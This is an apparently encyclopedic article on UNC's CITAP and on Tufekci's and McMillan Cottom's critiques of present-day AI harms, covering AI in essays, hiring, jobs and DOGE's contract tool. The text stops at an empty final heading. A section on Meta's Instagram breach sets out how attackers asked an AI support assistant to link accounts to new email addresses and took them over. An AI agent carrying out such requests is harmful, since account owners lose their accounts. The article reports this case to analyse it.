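# Scholars of UNC's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life in the public argument over present-day AI harms

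## The center, its scholars and what it says about AI

The Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) is a research center at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Its faculty study digital platforms and their effects on democracy. For most of the center's history they focused on Facebook, Twitter, Google search and political disinformation, and they turned to AI later. Two sociologists with ties to the center, Zeynep Tufekci and Tressie McMillan Cottom, have since become prominent critics of AI through their columns in *The New York Times*. Tufekci thinks today's AI is already good enough to disrupt society badly, while McMillan Cottom thinks it is a fairly modest technology that serves very powerful people. Both would rather discuss what existing systems do than what a future superintelligence might do.

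That preference puts them on one side of a long-running dispute. Present harms are the damage done to people or institutions by AI systems already in use, such as when a swindler clones a relative's voice, a teacher accuses an honest student because of faulty detection software, or an employer cuts jobs. Many recent examples involve large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations and use as the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who put present harms first often suspect that talk of superintelligence serves somebody's interests. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast episode with the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, the writer Gil Duran (2026) asked whether the "apocalyptic storyline" is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

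Catastrophic risk is the possibility that more capable AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics often call it speculative. Those who put it first usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or something beyond it, and they want to act early because nobody could undo the mistake afterwards. The dispute is only partly about present versus future harm. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) also makes predictions, warning of AI displacing ordinary political communication, wealth and power concentrating further, and trustworthy news sources withering. The two camps differ at least as much over whether to worry most about damage that spreads through employers, media and governments or damage that leaves nobody able to repair it.

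### Founding, money and purpose

UNC announced the center in July 2019, when the Knight Foundation, a philanthropy, committed about $50 million to research on technology and democracy at 11 institutions. UNC's share was $5 million. Luminate, another philanthropy, added $750,000 and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation $600,000, according to the UNC College of Arts & Sciences' *New Carolina research center to address 21st century questions on digital information*. The center has also given 2018 as its founding year, which may include time spent planning it.

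The founders were concerned about social media. Alice Marwick, then an assistant professor of communication, told the local news site Chapelboro that 15 years of relying on platforms to regulate themselves had not been good enough. Marwick thought proposed laws lacked empirical evidence, which the center could supply. The university mentioned AI once in its announcement, as a subject on which CITAP would become a leading source of information.

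CITAP's stated mission is more political than that of most technology research groups. The staff promise on the center's *About Us* page to prioritize "questions of power, social differences, and unequal dynamics" in pursuit of a just digital future. They claim in the *Annual Report 2022-2023* that no other American center gives race, history and social power such a prominent place in research on communication, politics and technology. In a paper from that year, Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, two of the center's principal investigators, argued that inequality, especially racial inequality, threatens democracy more than polarization does. The annual report also reprints a line that fits the center's later work on AI well: "Technical solutions to political problems are bound to fail." The center's scholars mostly come from communication, sociology, information science and law. They ask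 who gains and who loses, and their program doesn't require measuring how capable a given system is.

Inside Higher Ed reported at the time that the Knight money was a one-time gift for UNC to spend over six years. By 2022–2023 the center had an annual budget of about $2 million and had raised $7.5 million from foundations. It has also taken some money from Facebook, which its researchers study, to support a project of McGregor's on political identity that the center lists under 2021. In 2019 Gary Marchionini, the dean of UNC's School of Information and Library Science and a principal investigator, said that accepting tech companies' money raises ethical questions for researchers.

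CITAP continued after the six years ended in 2025. On July 1, 2026, UNC merged the School of Information and Library Science, the center's home, with its data science school to form the School of Data and Information Sciences. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina’s newest school* (2026), published that day, described the center as active and still supported by Knight and Hewlett. The catalog entry for UNC-Chapel Hill's *School of Data and Information Sciences* names the new school as CITAP's home, but the center's own page still listed the School of Information and Library Science.

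### Founders, arrivals and departures

The center's first leaders were Marchionini and four professors: Marwick, Kreiss, Tufekci and Deen Freelon, who applies computational methods to digital politics. McMillan Cottom joined later, in 2020, with McGregor and Francesca Tripodi, a sociologist who studies search engines. CITAP hired its first executive director, Kathryn Peters, around the same time.

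Of the four, only Kreiss remains. Freelon moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2023 and kept a tie to the center as a senior affiliate; Peters left that summer. Marwick became director of research at Data & Society, an independent research institute, in September 2024, as Data & Society (2024) announced. Tufekci's exit is harder to date. The UNC School of Information and Library Science's *New research center gets local and national media coverage* listed her in 2019 among those helping to lead the effort. By about the 2023–24 academic year, she no longer appeared on the roster CITAP published with its scholars' biographies. She wrote her columns on chatbots as a CITAP founder working elsewhere. She was at Columbia University when her column on ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and she is now at Princeton.

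In August 2026 CITAP's *People* page listed five principal investigators: Kreiss, Tripodi, McMillan Cottom, McGregor and Meredith Clark, a scholar of race and political communication who came from Northeastern University. Corban Davis runs the center day to day as executive director. Kreiss was faculty director a year earlier.

McMillan Cottom is a current member of the center and Tufekci a former one, but their columns express their own views. The center has publicized some of McMillan Cottom's columns without necessarily endorsing their arguments. It promoted her work for the *Times* in its annual report and reprinted on its website a passage from her column on ChatGPT, in which she wrote that the program can "only mimic a writer."

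### What its other scholars have argued

Tripodi's most relevant work predates ChatGPT. In her 2022 book *The Propagandists' Playbook*, she showed that search engines become easier to manipulate as they replace links with direct answers. Propagandists pick phrases about which little reliable material exists, publish their own, and signal to their audience what to look up. People who search for those phrases find the propaganda and feel they worked it out for themselves. Chatbots are designed to give direct answers, so the same worry applies to them, although the book's evidence is about search. Tripodi now also studies how AI changes the way people look for information.

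Marwick took up generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material) in a 2023 essay for *WIRED*, while still at UNC. Duke University's *AI Ethics Learning Toolkit* lists the essay under the title "You are not responsible for your own online Privacy." It grew out of a book in which Marwick argued that privacy is "networked." Companies pool data from many sources, and the design of their platforms determines what information gets out, so one careful person can do little alone. Privacy violations do the most harm to people who are already marginalized, and Marwick argues that generative AI makes these harms worse. It follows that the remedy is to change law and platform design, whereas much privacy advice tells individuals to check their settings.

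After leaving UNC, Marwick was the guest on "AI is Not Inevitable," an episode of a Purdue University podcast produced by CAPT. By then, her former colleagues had publicly endorsed nearly the same statement.

### The 2025 statement with Tübingen

The closest thing to a position of the center itself is *AI Governance & Democracy* (Clark, Baur and colleagues, 2025), a statement of principles from August 5, 2025. In it, a group that met in Chapel Hill in March 2025 sets out what it thinks democratic control of AI requires and what researchers should study next. Twenty people signed as individuals, twelve from UNC and eight from the University of Tübingen in Germany. The first name on the list is Jaylexia Clark, a postdoctoral fellow at the center, and Kreiss signed as CITAP's faculty director. The other four current principal investigators, including McMillan Cottom, did not sign, and neither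 did Tufekci. Still, the center presented the statement on its website, and on social media it led with the statement's boldest claim, that AI is "not inevitable" and that how it develops and how far it spreads are matters for "democratic governance."

Much of the text concerns relations between the United States and the European Union. The two had a joint forum for such questions, the Trade and Technology Council, which stopped meeting after Donald Trump's election in 2024. The signatories want the discussion to continue without it. They also compare the two legal definitions of AI. The American one describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The European one adds that a system may have varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The signatories read the American definition as describing what AI does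 technically and the European one as immediately raising the question of risk, and they think any shared vocabulary would need both.

Their principles come under six headings:

| Heading | What the signatories ask for |
|---|---|
| Democratic values, justice and social cohesion | Build democratic resilience; keep extremists from exploiting the changes AI brings; accept different styles of regulation so long as they respect democracy, fairness and justice; protect autonomy and social ties as surveillance grows |
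| Accountability, transparency and standards | Openness about who develops and owns AI; open standards for building and using it |
| Ethical, human-centered research | Work alongside affected communities; rank collective benefit above efficiency; distribute the benefits fairly; teach the public about risks and benefits |
| Human rights and self-determination | Guard privacy, children and vulnerable groups; keep strong intellectual property rights for humans; deal with dependence on a few providers and with concentrated power |
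| Workforce and economic stability | Protect workers from upheaval, bad conditions and precarity; preserve meaningful human work |
| Environmental responsibility | Support green computing, including assessments of AI's environmental impact and use of resources |

The research goals cover democratic oversight, law, social and economic effects, extremism and community engagement, and infrastructure and the environment. Some are broad enough to mean almost anything, but others would make workable studies. For example, the signatories want to measure how AI surveillance at work affects people's participation in democracy, and whether economic insecurity makes them more open to extremist narratives. They also want stronger antitrust law against market concentration, rules that force companies to disclose who owns AI and whether it makes money, and limits in criminal procedure on how police use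 AI. They ask how workers, shareholders and others affected could share the productivity gains equitably, and whether AI's help against climate change outweighs its environmental harm.

Some of these questions are in tension with the principles. The signatories commit themselves to protecting workers from destabilization by AI, but they also list AI's measurable effects on workforce stability as something to find out. Committing to protection before measuring the harm is defensible in a precautionary program, but it means the statement is not evidence that the harm is under way.

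The signatories call the claim about inevitability their "common assumption" and do not argue for it. On a modest reading, it means that law and politics shape which systems companies build and how people use them. That is hard to deny, since the EU's AI Act already sets more oversight for some uses than for others. On a stronger reading, a public could reject the technology altogether. The research goals fit the modest reading. One is to find out which policies protect workers' autonomy "while enabling beneficial AI integration." The signatories are also working out how to share the productivity gains, so they presumably expect AI to produce some.

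"Democratic governance" is also a difficult term. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that included removing regulations on AI development. An elected government is still governing when it decides to regulate less. The signatories use "democratic" to mean more than elected, since they think democratic AI reflects transparency, accountability, inclusivity and public participation. Someone who does not share this broader definition could accept that AI is subject to democratic control and still reject most of the table above.

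The signatories do not mention extinction, loss of human control or AGI. The closest they come is a plan to explore alternatives to "dystopian and/or extremist narratives." They also do not say how capable they think AI is. They write that it "rapidly reshapes global society" and credit it with significant research advances, which sounds more like Tufekci than McMillan Cottom, but they do not discuss any particular system or give any measure of what one can do.

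## Zeynep Tufekci: AI that is good enough to disrupt

Tufekci had been warning about algorithms for ten years before ChatGPT came out. In 2012, while *MIT Technology Review* was describing how Facebook's algorithms got young Americans to vote, she wrote her first op-ed for *The New York Times*, on what political campaigns could do with the same tools and no oversight. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, she recalled that people thought she was exaggerating (The Tech, *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks*). She later turned to the platforms themselves. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) picked out two examples from her TED talk: advertisers could offer trips to Las Vegas to people with bipolar disorder just as a manic phase begins, and Facebook had brought hundreds of thousands of extra voters to the polls by changing how it displayed a message. In *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make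 People Click on Ads*, Tufekci said that robots running amok are a distant threat and that she was more afraid of how powerful people would use AI to control everyone else.

### ChatGPT and the school essay

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Tufekci wrote in *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* that it was a significant advance and could write about as well as a good high school student. She had asked it about journalists' use of hacked material, cryptocurrency regulation and democratic backsliding in the United States, and found the answers clear and well reasoned. On harder topics it sometimes gave her convincing answers that were wrong, and she thought only someone who already knew the subject would notice. Those wrong answers fit Plato's complaint that writing would give people "the show of wisdom without the reality."

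Teachers usually assign essays so that students learn to research a topic, judge claims and build an argument as they write, and a student who hands in ChatGPT's version skips all of that. Tufekci proposed flipping the classroom. Students would listen to recorded lectures and do their research at home, with a chatbot if they liked, then check what they had found and write the essay in class with a teacher present. She compared this to letting advanced math students use calculators for steps they have already mastered.

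She also expected schools to respond badly. Flipped classrooms need more teachers who give detailed feedback, so without fair funding some students would submit text they didn't understand while others learned to do more demanding work. Other schools would treat AI only as a means of cheating. During the pandemic, some schools had made students take tests in front of automated eye-tracking systems, and she predicted an arms race of plagiarism software that would inevitably accuse some honest students.

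Robert Zaretsky, who teaches at the University of Houston, thought the remedy came too late. In The American Scholar's *Words, Words, Words*, he wrote that the college essay had died years before ChatGPT, because most of his students saw no point in writing and didn't want to learn how. Moving the essay into the classroom wouldn't change that. He asked instead whether universities might recover something of Plato's Academy, where people learned through unscripted conversation, though he admitted nobody could scale it up. His evidence is three decades of his own teaching. It bears on whether students will learn anything, but not on the narrower problem of cheating, because a teacher who watches students write knows who wrote what, even in a bored class.

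### DeepSeek and Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence

In a 2023 interview, GZERO Media's *One big thing missing from the AI conversation*, Tufekci was already stressing what AI could infer about people and whole countries once it was cheap and widespread. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave her a better example in January 2025, when it released a model that performed on par with America's best, apparently at a fraction of the cost and despite American restrictions on chip exports. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download, copy and modify its trained parameters.

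Her column on the episode, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, argues that nobody could ever have contained the technology. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because only a few specialists could design them and every bomb needs fissile material. The core idea behind today's AI, however, dates from the 1940s, and the data and expertise are spread around the world. Developing a model is very expensive, but the finished weights of some models fit on a USB stick. She called containment a "self-serving fiction" that AI companies had sold to politicians in order to hobble their competitors.

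Tufekci thinks we have already passed a turning point, which she calls Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence: AI that is "fast, cheap, scalable and useful for a wide range of purposes," even if it doesn't match a human at anything. She objects to the industry's habit of treating AGI as the real turning point and everything before it as preparation. She wants governments to harden computer networks, which would also help against ordinary hackers, and to ask how companies and states could use existing AI to entrench themselves, erode rights and worsen inequality.

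Tufekci could be wrong about containment and still right about disruption, because good-enough AI could upset schools and courts even if governments managed to lock up the best models. She is also less hostile to regulation than the column suggests. She rejects trying to stop the technology from spreading, but is happy for governments to regulate what companies do with it. At MIT that month she called it naive to think any country could keep AI to itself. In a London lecture in June 2026, described in Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), she urged governments to mandate guardrails and compared AI companies to polluters whom nobody makes clean up. She criticized the EU's data protection law for reducing a public crisis to individual consent, which is close to Marwick's complaint about privacy settings.

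### Plausibility engines

Tufekci wrote about two failures in 2025 of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Hitler. On July 11, Tufekci (2025) argued that because chatbots like Grok produce fluent conversation, people find it extremely hard not to think of them as having a humanlike intelligence. She called them "plausibility engines" rather than truth seekers or reasoning machines. They take in enormous amounts of text and compute the output that seems most plausible.

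If someone asks a model for the capital of France, "Paris" is both the most plausible answer and the true one. But if a lawyer asks for a precedent to support an unusual argument, an imaginary case with realistic names, a court and a year may look just as plausible as a real one. The model produces both in the same way, so on this account a fabricated answer isn't a malfunction.

The training text and the instructions a company gives the model also affect what counts as plausible. The text includes great literature and what Tufekci called "the most vile elements of the internet," so a small change in instructions can lead the model to produce a Nazi rant. xAI blamed the May episode on an unauthorized change to the instructions.

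The phrase explains well how a model can be fluent and wrong at once, but it is less useful for predicting how often that will happen. If a model's most plausible answer were nearly always true, most users would have little reason to care about the difference between plausible and true answers.

### The wrong nightmares

Tufekci brought these ideas together on December 2, 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. She spoke to nearly 10,000 people, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). She begins her abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, by saying that optimists and doomers both treat AGI or superintelligence as the pivotal moment, and so keep measuring AI against people. She thinks this is the wrong benchmark, because generative AI isn't a dim human on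 a chip who gradually gets smarter.

Her favorite comparison is the car. Early observers saw a horseless carriage and asked whether it was faster than a horse and would frighten the horses. She told a radiology conference that same week that they should have asked about pollution, demand for oil and the growth of suburbs. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reports that she attributes such effects to scale, since swapping one horse for one car changes little but swapping 100,000 changes how a whole system works. A technology causes this kind of change by making something people already want cheap and easy, and it doesn't have to be better than what it replaces.

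Tufekci uses the printing press as her example of how badly this can go. The Catholic Church expected it to produce more Latin Bibles and more indulgences to sell, but the result was Martin Luther's pamphlets, the Reformation and a split church. In the abstract, she adds that the religious wars that followed caused proportionally more deaths than all other major wars and pandemics since combined. That can't be right as a share of the world's population, because the Second World War alone killed around 3 percent of the people then alive, and the usual estimates for Europe's wars of religion are lower. It may hold for the German lands, which lost perhaps a fifth of their people or more in the Thirty Years' War. Her argument doesn't need the statistic, which makes the analogy sound scarier than it should.

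The most original step in Tufekci's argument is that societies use difficulty as evidence. An essay shows effort because writing one is hard. She told the radiologists that with school essays, "the pain is the point." A video shows that an event took place because videos used to be hard to fake, and a carefully tailored job application shows sincerity because few people would write one for a job they didn't want. Once AI makes all of these easy to produce, they stop being evidence, even though they look better than ever. At NeurIPS she listed accuracy, effort, veracity, authenticity, sincerity and "even humanity" among the things that existing AI makes harder to prove. In London she added that courts are struggling with AI-written filings and that a glut of information is slowing science.

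She then asks what people will use as proof instead. Some teachers already require students to write on camera. Klenske reports her saying that if nobody can trust images, recordings or testimonials, the same solution on a larger scale could be extreme, centralized surveillance, and her nightmare is therefore "less Terminator and more Big Brother." In London she described people scanning their irises to prove that they are human, which would give a few technology companies billions of biometric records. Institutions could also rely more on credentials such as diplomas, references and past ratings, which is less sinister but favors people who already have them.

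This is something of a change from her TED talk, where she called *1984* a great book but the wrong dystopia for this century. It is also in some tension with her 2022 advice, since a teacher who supervises essay writing is a mild version of the camera. The two presumably differ in degree and in who does the watching, but she hasn't drawn a precise line. She told the radiologists that she is optimistic about AI's benefits and that humans, herself included, are bad at predicting the future.

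### A toy example: the cover letter

Tufekci used job applications to make this point at MIT, and they are easy to put into numbers. The figures below are imaginary.

An employer receives 100 applications, 20 from suitable people and 80 from unsuitable ones. Writing a tailored letter takes an evening. That is usually worth it for suitable applicants, who would probably interview well, and 16 of the 20 write one. Most of the unsuitable applicants would fail the interview anyway and send a generic letter, but 8 of the 80 write a tailored one. The employer now has 24 tailored letters, two thirds of them from suitable people. If she interviews five of these 24 applicants at random, she can expect to meet three or four good candidates.

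Then writing a letter stops taking effort. Everyone sends a tailored one, so the employer can learn nothing from the letters. If the employer now interviews five applicants at random, one on average will be good. Applications are also easier to send, so suppose another 100 unsuitable people apply.

| | Letters cost an evening | Letters are free | Free, with 100 more applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
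| Tailored letters | 24 | 100 | 200 |
| From suitable candidates | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that a tailored letter comes from a suitable candidate | 67% | 20% | 10% |

The candidates were no worse and the average letter was better, but the employer could no longer identify good candidates by their letters. Tufekci expects employers to screen letters with software, but software that reads only the letters has the same problem.

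### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested something very close to this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. They used about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The sample covers the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, the platform introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals, and the economists could see who used it.

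To measure tailoring, they had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had understood the task. They gave double weight to criteria about the specific job, and no credit on those criteria to proposals copied almost word for word from the same freelancer's earlier ones. Total scores could range from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, that time averaged only a minute and a half, but it still worked as a signal. Freelancers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and those who wrote more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

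To measure how much employers valued tailored proposals, the economists calculated the price cut that would help a freelancer as much as making her proposal one standard deviation more tailored. They made the same calculation for her reputation score on the platform.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Price cut equal to more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
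| Price cut equal to better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| More tailored proposals predict five-star work | Yes | No |

Except for the number of applications, the later figures come from jobs posted after late March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust. Proposals from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9 for tailoring, and among these, freelancers who spent longer got lower scores. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could no longer see it in the proposal.

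This is good evidence for Tufekci's mechanism, with one correction. In The Tech's account of her MIT lecture, employers face applications they can't tell apart. On Freelancer.com, proposals varied more after ChatGPT than before, so employers could tell them apart, but the differences no longer meant much. The reputation figures also fit the worry about credentials. Employers seem to have put more weight on a freelancer's record, which hurts newcomers, although the doubling of applications per job might have led employers to do this anyway.

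A before-and-after comparison can't isolate how much damage this did, because AI also changed what freelancers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed those shifts in actual hiring, and they may overstate the effect so far, since employers in the later data still gave some weight to tailoring.

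The simulated losses are also small overall. Wages fall by 5%, and the total benefit to workers and employers together falls by 1%. Employers gain very slightly because they pay less for the weaker people they hire. This outcome is unfair to good programmers but far milder than the "chaos and destruction" in Tufekci's abstract. However, a bad hire on a $150 job doesn't cost much, and a court that can't tell real evidence from fake has a much bigger problem. The study can't show how far its result applies to other settings.

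### The Instagram takeovers and verifiable work

Tufekci's column of June 30, 2026, "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact," is about where AI can do a job by itself. Simanaitis quotes it at length in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*. Her main example is Meta, which had let an AI assistant handle customer support. Scammers, she wrote, "essentially talked the A.I. into" handing over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House.

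Other sources support the basic facts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker uses a connection that appears to come from near the victim's home town, requests a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. The attacker tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address, then uses the code it sends there to set a new password. The hackers said the trick failed on any account with multi-factor login. Meta reported in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on April 17, six weeks before the company discovered it on May 31. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In A.I. Blunder, More Than 34,000 Instagram Accounts Were Attacked*, found the higher figure in internal Meta documents, though it may include accounts that attackers targeted without getting in. The Business & Human Rights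 Resource Centre (2026) noted that Meta had advertised its AI support system in March as a way to prevent account takeovers.

The cause is more contested. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended." It blames a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, nobody needed to manipulate the chatbot, and a web form with the same bug would have given the accounts away just as readily. Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that a patch could solve the problem. He argued that there are many other such tactics, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this work.

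Schneier may well be right about chatbots in general, but the attacker in the video does little persuading. He simply asks for something and the system does it. The case is better evidence of a company rushing a cheap tool into a sensitive job than of a plausibility engine being persuaded to ignore its instructions. It still fits the idea of Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence.

Tufekci's other examples are weaker. She cites an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly promised a customer a refund, but that conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so we can learn little from it about modern language models. She also mentions a McDonald's drive-through bot that added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order.

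She concludes from these cases that AI does well in verifiable domains, where an automated process can definitively check whether the output is right or wrong. Her main example is coding, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Most jobs aren't like that, and she names surgeons, customer service agents and fourth-grade teachers. She thinks training a model only on peer-reviewed articles wouldn't help, because it would still be estimating what is probable.

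The line is useful, but it separates tasks within a job more than it separates jobs. One question that came up in customer service, whether an email address matches the one on file, is very easy to verify. Tests can show that a program runs without showing that it does what the client needed. Tufekci's own suggestions also cross the line. In London she recommended AI for wills and estate planning, with a human professional checking the result.

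This column is also in some tension with the rest of her argument. If AI is unreliable at most work, what is it good enough for? The answer seems to depend on who is harmed by the mistakes. A job seeker can send out 200 machine-written letters and lose nothing if most of them are bad, and a scammer is in the same position, but a surgeon is not. Meta was somewhere in between, because it got automated support and its users lost their accounts when the support failed.

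## Tressie McMillan Cottom: modest technology, large political power

McMillan Cottom worked in enrollment at two for-profit colleges before she went to graduate school to study the industry, according to WPR's *Tressie McMillan Cottom*. Her book *Lower Ed* (2017) argues that such colleges grew fast because jobs had become less secure and employers wanted more credentials without paying for the training. People with little money borrowed heavily to buy degrees of doubtful value. Her 2020 article "Where Platform Capitalism and Racial Capitalism Meet" makes a similar argument about digital platforms. It describes "predatory inclusion," in which companies offer marginalized people a way to get ahead, but on terms that mostly benefit the companies. She looks at AI much as she looks at for-profit degrees, which can make money without being good as long as their buyers are anxious and have few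 alternatives.

### From mimicry to mid tech

Her first column on ChatGPT, *Writers and Machine in the Era of AI*, came out in December 2022, the same month as Tufekci's. She granted that the program was good enough to leave professors unsure whether using it counted as cheating, but its essays creeped her out because they were competent and empty. She defined voice as a relationship between the writer, the reader and the world, which a program could only imitate. The essays reminded her of a holiday song she had heard in a grocery store, which had all the right notes but sounded like Muzak. Drawing on the history of technology, she predicted that after the early promises and fear, such tools would catch on, under-deliver and settle into a smaller role.

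By her definition, a voice needs a person behind it, so nothing a chatbot writes could refute her point about voice. For the same reason, the point does little to support her prediction. An employer who wants a product description isn't looking for a relationship with the writer, and can still replace a copywriter with a chatbot whose text has no voice.

By March 2025 she was calling such things "mid tech," after the slang word for mediocre. In *The tech fantasy that powers AI is running on fumes*, a *Times* column that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, she used the term for technologies that promise transformation and deliver modest improvements. Stores promised seamless self-checkout, but cashiers still do the job better. Facial recognition hasn't shortened the security lines at airports. Most people use AI for tasks like planning meals and writing emails that nobody wants.

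One of her examples doesn't fit. She mocks enthusiasts whose most exciting example is a brief that once took two days and will now take two hours. If that is true, a lawyer who works eight hours a day can write briefs eight times as fast. People who read the brief may not notice much change, but the junior lawyers who used to write it would. "Mid" describes how much the product improves, and a firm may need far fewer people to make a product that is only slightly better.

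### Why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers

McMillan Cottom links mid tech to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which she describes as fizzles that change some jobs and eventually become background noise. The economists use the term more specifically, for automation that is just good enough to replace workers but saves little money. In their work, automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also cuts costs, so firms can lower prices and expand, and some of that expansion creates jobs. With a so-so technology, the savings are so small that hardly any new hiring follows.

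Suppose a supermarket chain replaces 50 cashiers with machines, and each cashier costs it $40,000 a year. The numbers are imaginary.

| | So-so machines | Excellent machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved per year | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Cost of the machines per year | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Net saving | $0.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Jobs the saving could pay for elsewhere at the same wage | 2 or 3 | 40 |

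The same 50 people lose their jobs in both cases. Leaving aside whoever builds the machines, workers as a group lose far more from the mediocre ones. This supports McMillan Cottom's case better than her own description does, because it explains why someone unimpressed by AI might worry about it more, at least when it comes to jobs.

### Experts and the parasite

She accepts that AI can be very useful to experts. It can speed up the reading of radiology scans, but that helps only patients who have a doctor to act on the results. Researchers who analyze data with AI need to know how to check its work. The investor Mark Cuban had imagined that a worker with "zero education" who uses AI would often be more productive than a skilled worker without it. McMillan Cottom replied that the uneducated worker wouldn't know what to ask.

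This leads to her best-known image, of AI as a parasite that attaches itself to a system of learning other people built and speeds up some of the decisions. The two can live together as long as the parasite doesn't starve its host, but AI's most compelling selling point is what she calls "expertise without experts," the idea that institutions can have fewer teachers, fewer degrees and fewer workers.

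Cottom had seen a similar pattern with massive open online courses, which in the 2010s were supposed to let one professor teach tens of thousands of students. The courses could barely add to real teaching, let alone replace it. Universities cut their experts anyway, and most of those experts haven't returned. She says all her academic friends have now come across a peer review or letter of recommendation that AI obviously wrote. A reviewer can produce such a review without reading the research.

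Economists would recognize the problem, although she doesn't put it in their terms. Training a beginner costs a firm money, and if the beginner leaves, the next employer gets much of the benefit. When AI can do beginners' tasks, each firm has a reason to hire fewer beginners and recruit experts trained elsewhere. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experts to recruit. This could happen even if AI never becomes as good as an expert. If it does become that good, which looks much more plausible than it did in March 2025, AI may no longer depend on human experts, and her conclusion would have to change.

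### The "munchable" contracts

McMillan Cottom ends the column with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which had reportedly considered using AI to look for waste. She argues that whether someone's work is wasteful is a subjective judgment that AI can't make, but that AI can supply numbers to a boss who has already decided. She concludes that mid tech in the wrong hands is "an anti-labor hammer."

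DOGE was building almost exactly such a tool that month. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined on March 17, 2025, and the next day wrote a program to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to a ProPublica report that Truthout republished. He had no experience in health care or government. He told an AI model to mark as "munchable" anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care," but ProPublica reported that neither he nor the model was equipped to make that distinction. The model flagged the department's internet service. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

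This supports her main point. The subjective judgment was in Lavingia's instructions, and the program turned it into a list with dollar figures. A better model might have extracted the amounts correctly, but its output would still have depended on a guess about what counts as supporting patient care.

The motive is less clear. Lavingia told ProPublica that President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and that nobody could go through 90,000 of them by hand in that time. He sounds more like someone with an impossible deadline than someone manufacturing evidence, though whoever set the deadline may have cared little about accuracy. He also admitted that there were mistakes. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* reports that the VA's press secretary praised DOGE's work but said that employees review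 each contract several times before the department cancels or shrinks it.

The department did cancel about 600 contracts. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* says these included contracts for gene sequencing devices for cancer research and tools for measuring nursing care, and describes AI's role in choosing what to cut as prominent and undisclosed. We can't tell from this how many contracts would have survived without the program. The tool evaluated contracts with private companies, so its use isn't direct evidence for her more specific claim that AI demoralized federal workers.

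### The missing junior workers

The column argues more broadly that mid-tech revolutions justify employing fewer people and asking those who remain to do more with less. Research from 2026 only partly supports this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

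Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November 2026, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must therefore explain at least part of the Canadian decline, and the same could be true elsewhere. Employers tend to cut back on beginners first when they are worried about the economy.

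If AI is responsible for the American and French gaps, they look more like the parasite than the hammer. Employers are keeping experienced workers and hiring fewer of the beginners who would have become experienced later. There are at least two possible explanations. AI may do junior work well, in which case it isn't very mid. Or managers may believe the advertising and have stopped hiring for jobs that AI can't do. McMillan Cottom's account favors the second explanation, but employment figures alone can't establish which is right. They also don't measure whether the people who kept their jobs have more to do or feel worse about their work.

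### Is hype the wrong target?

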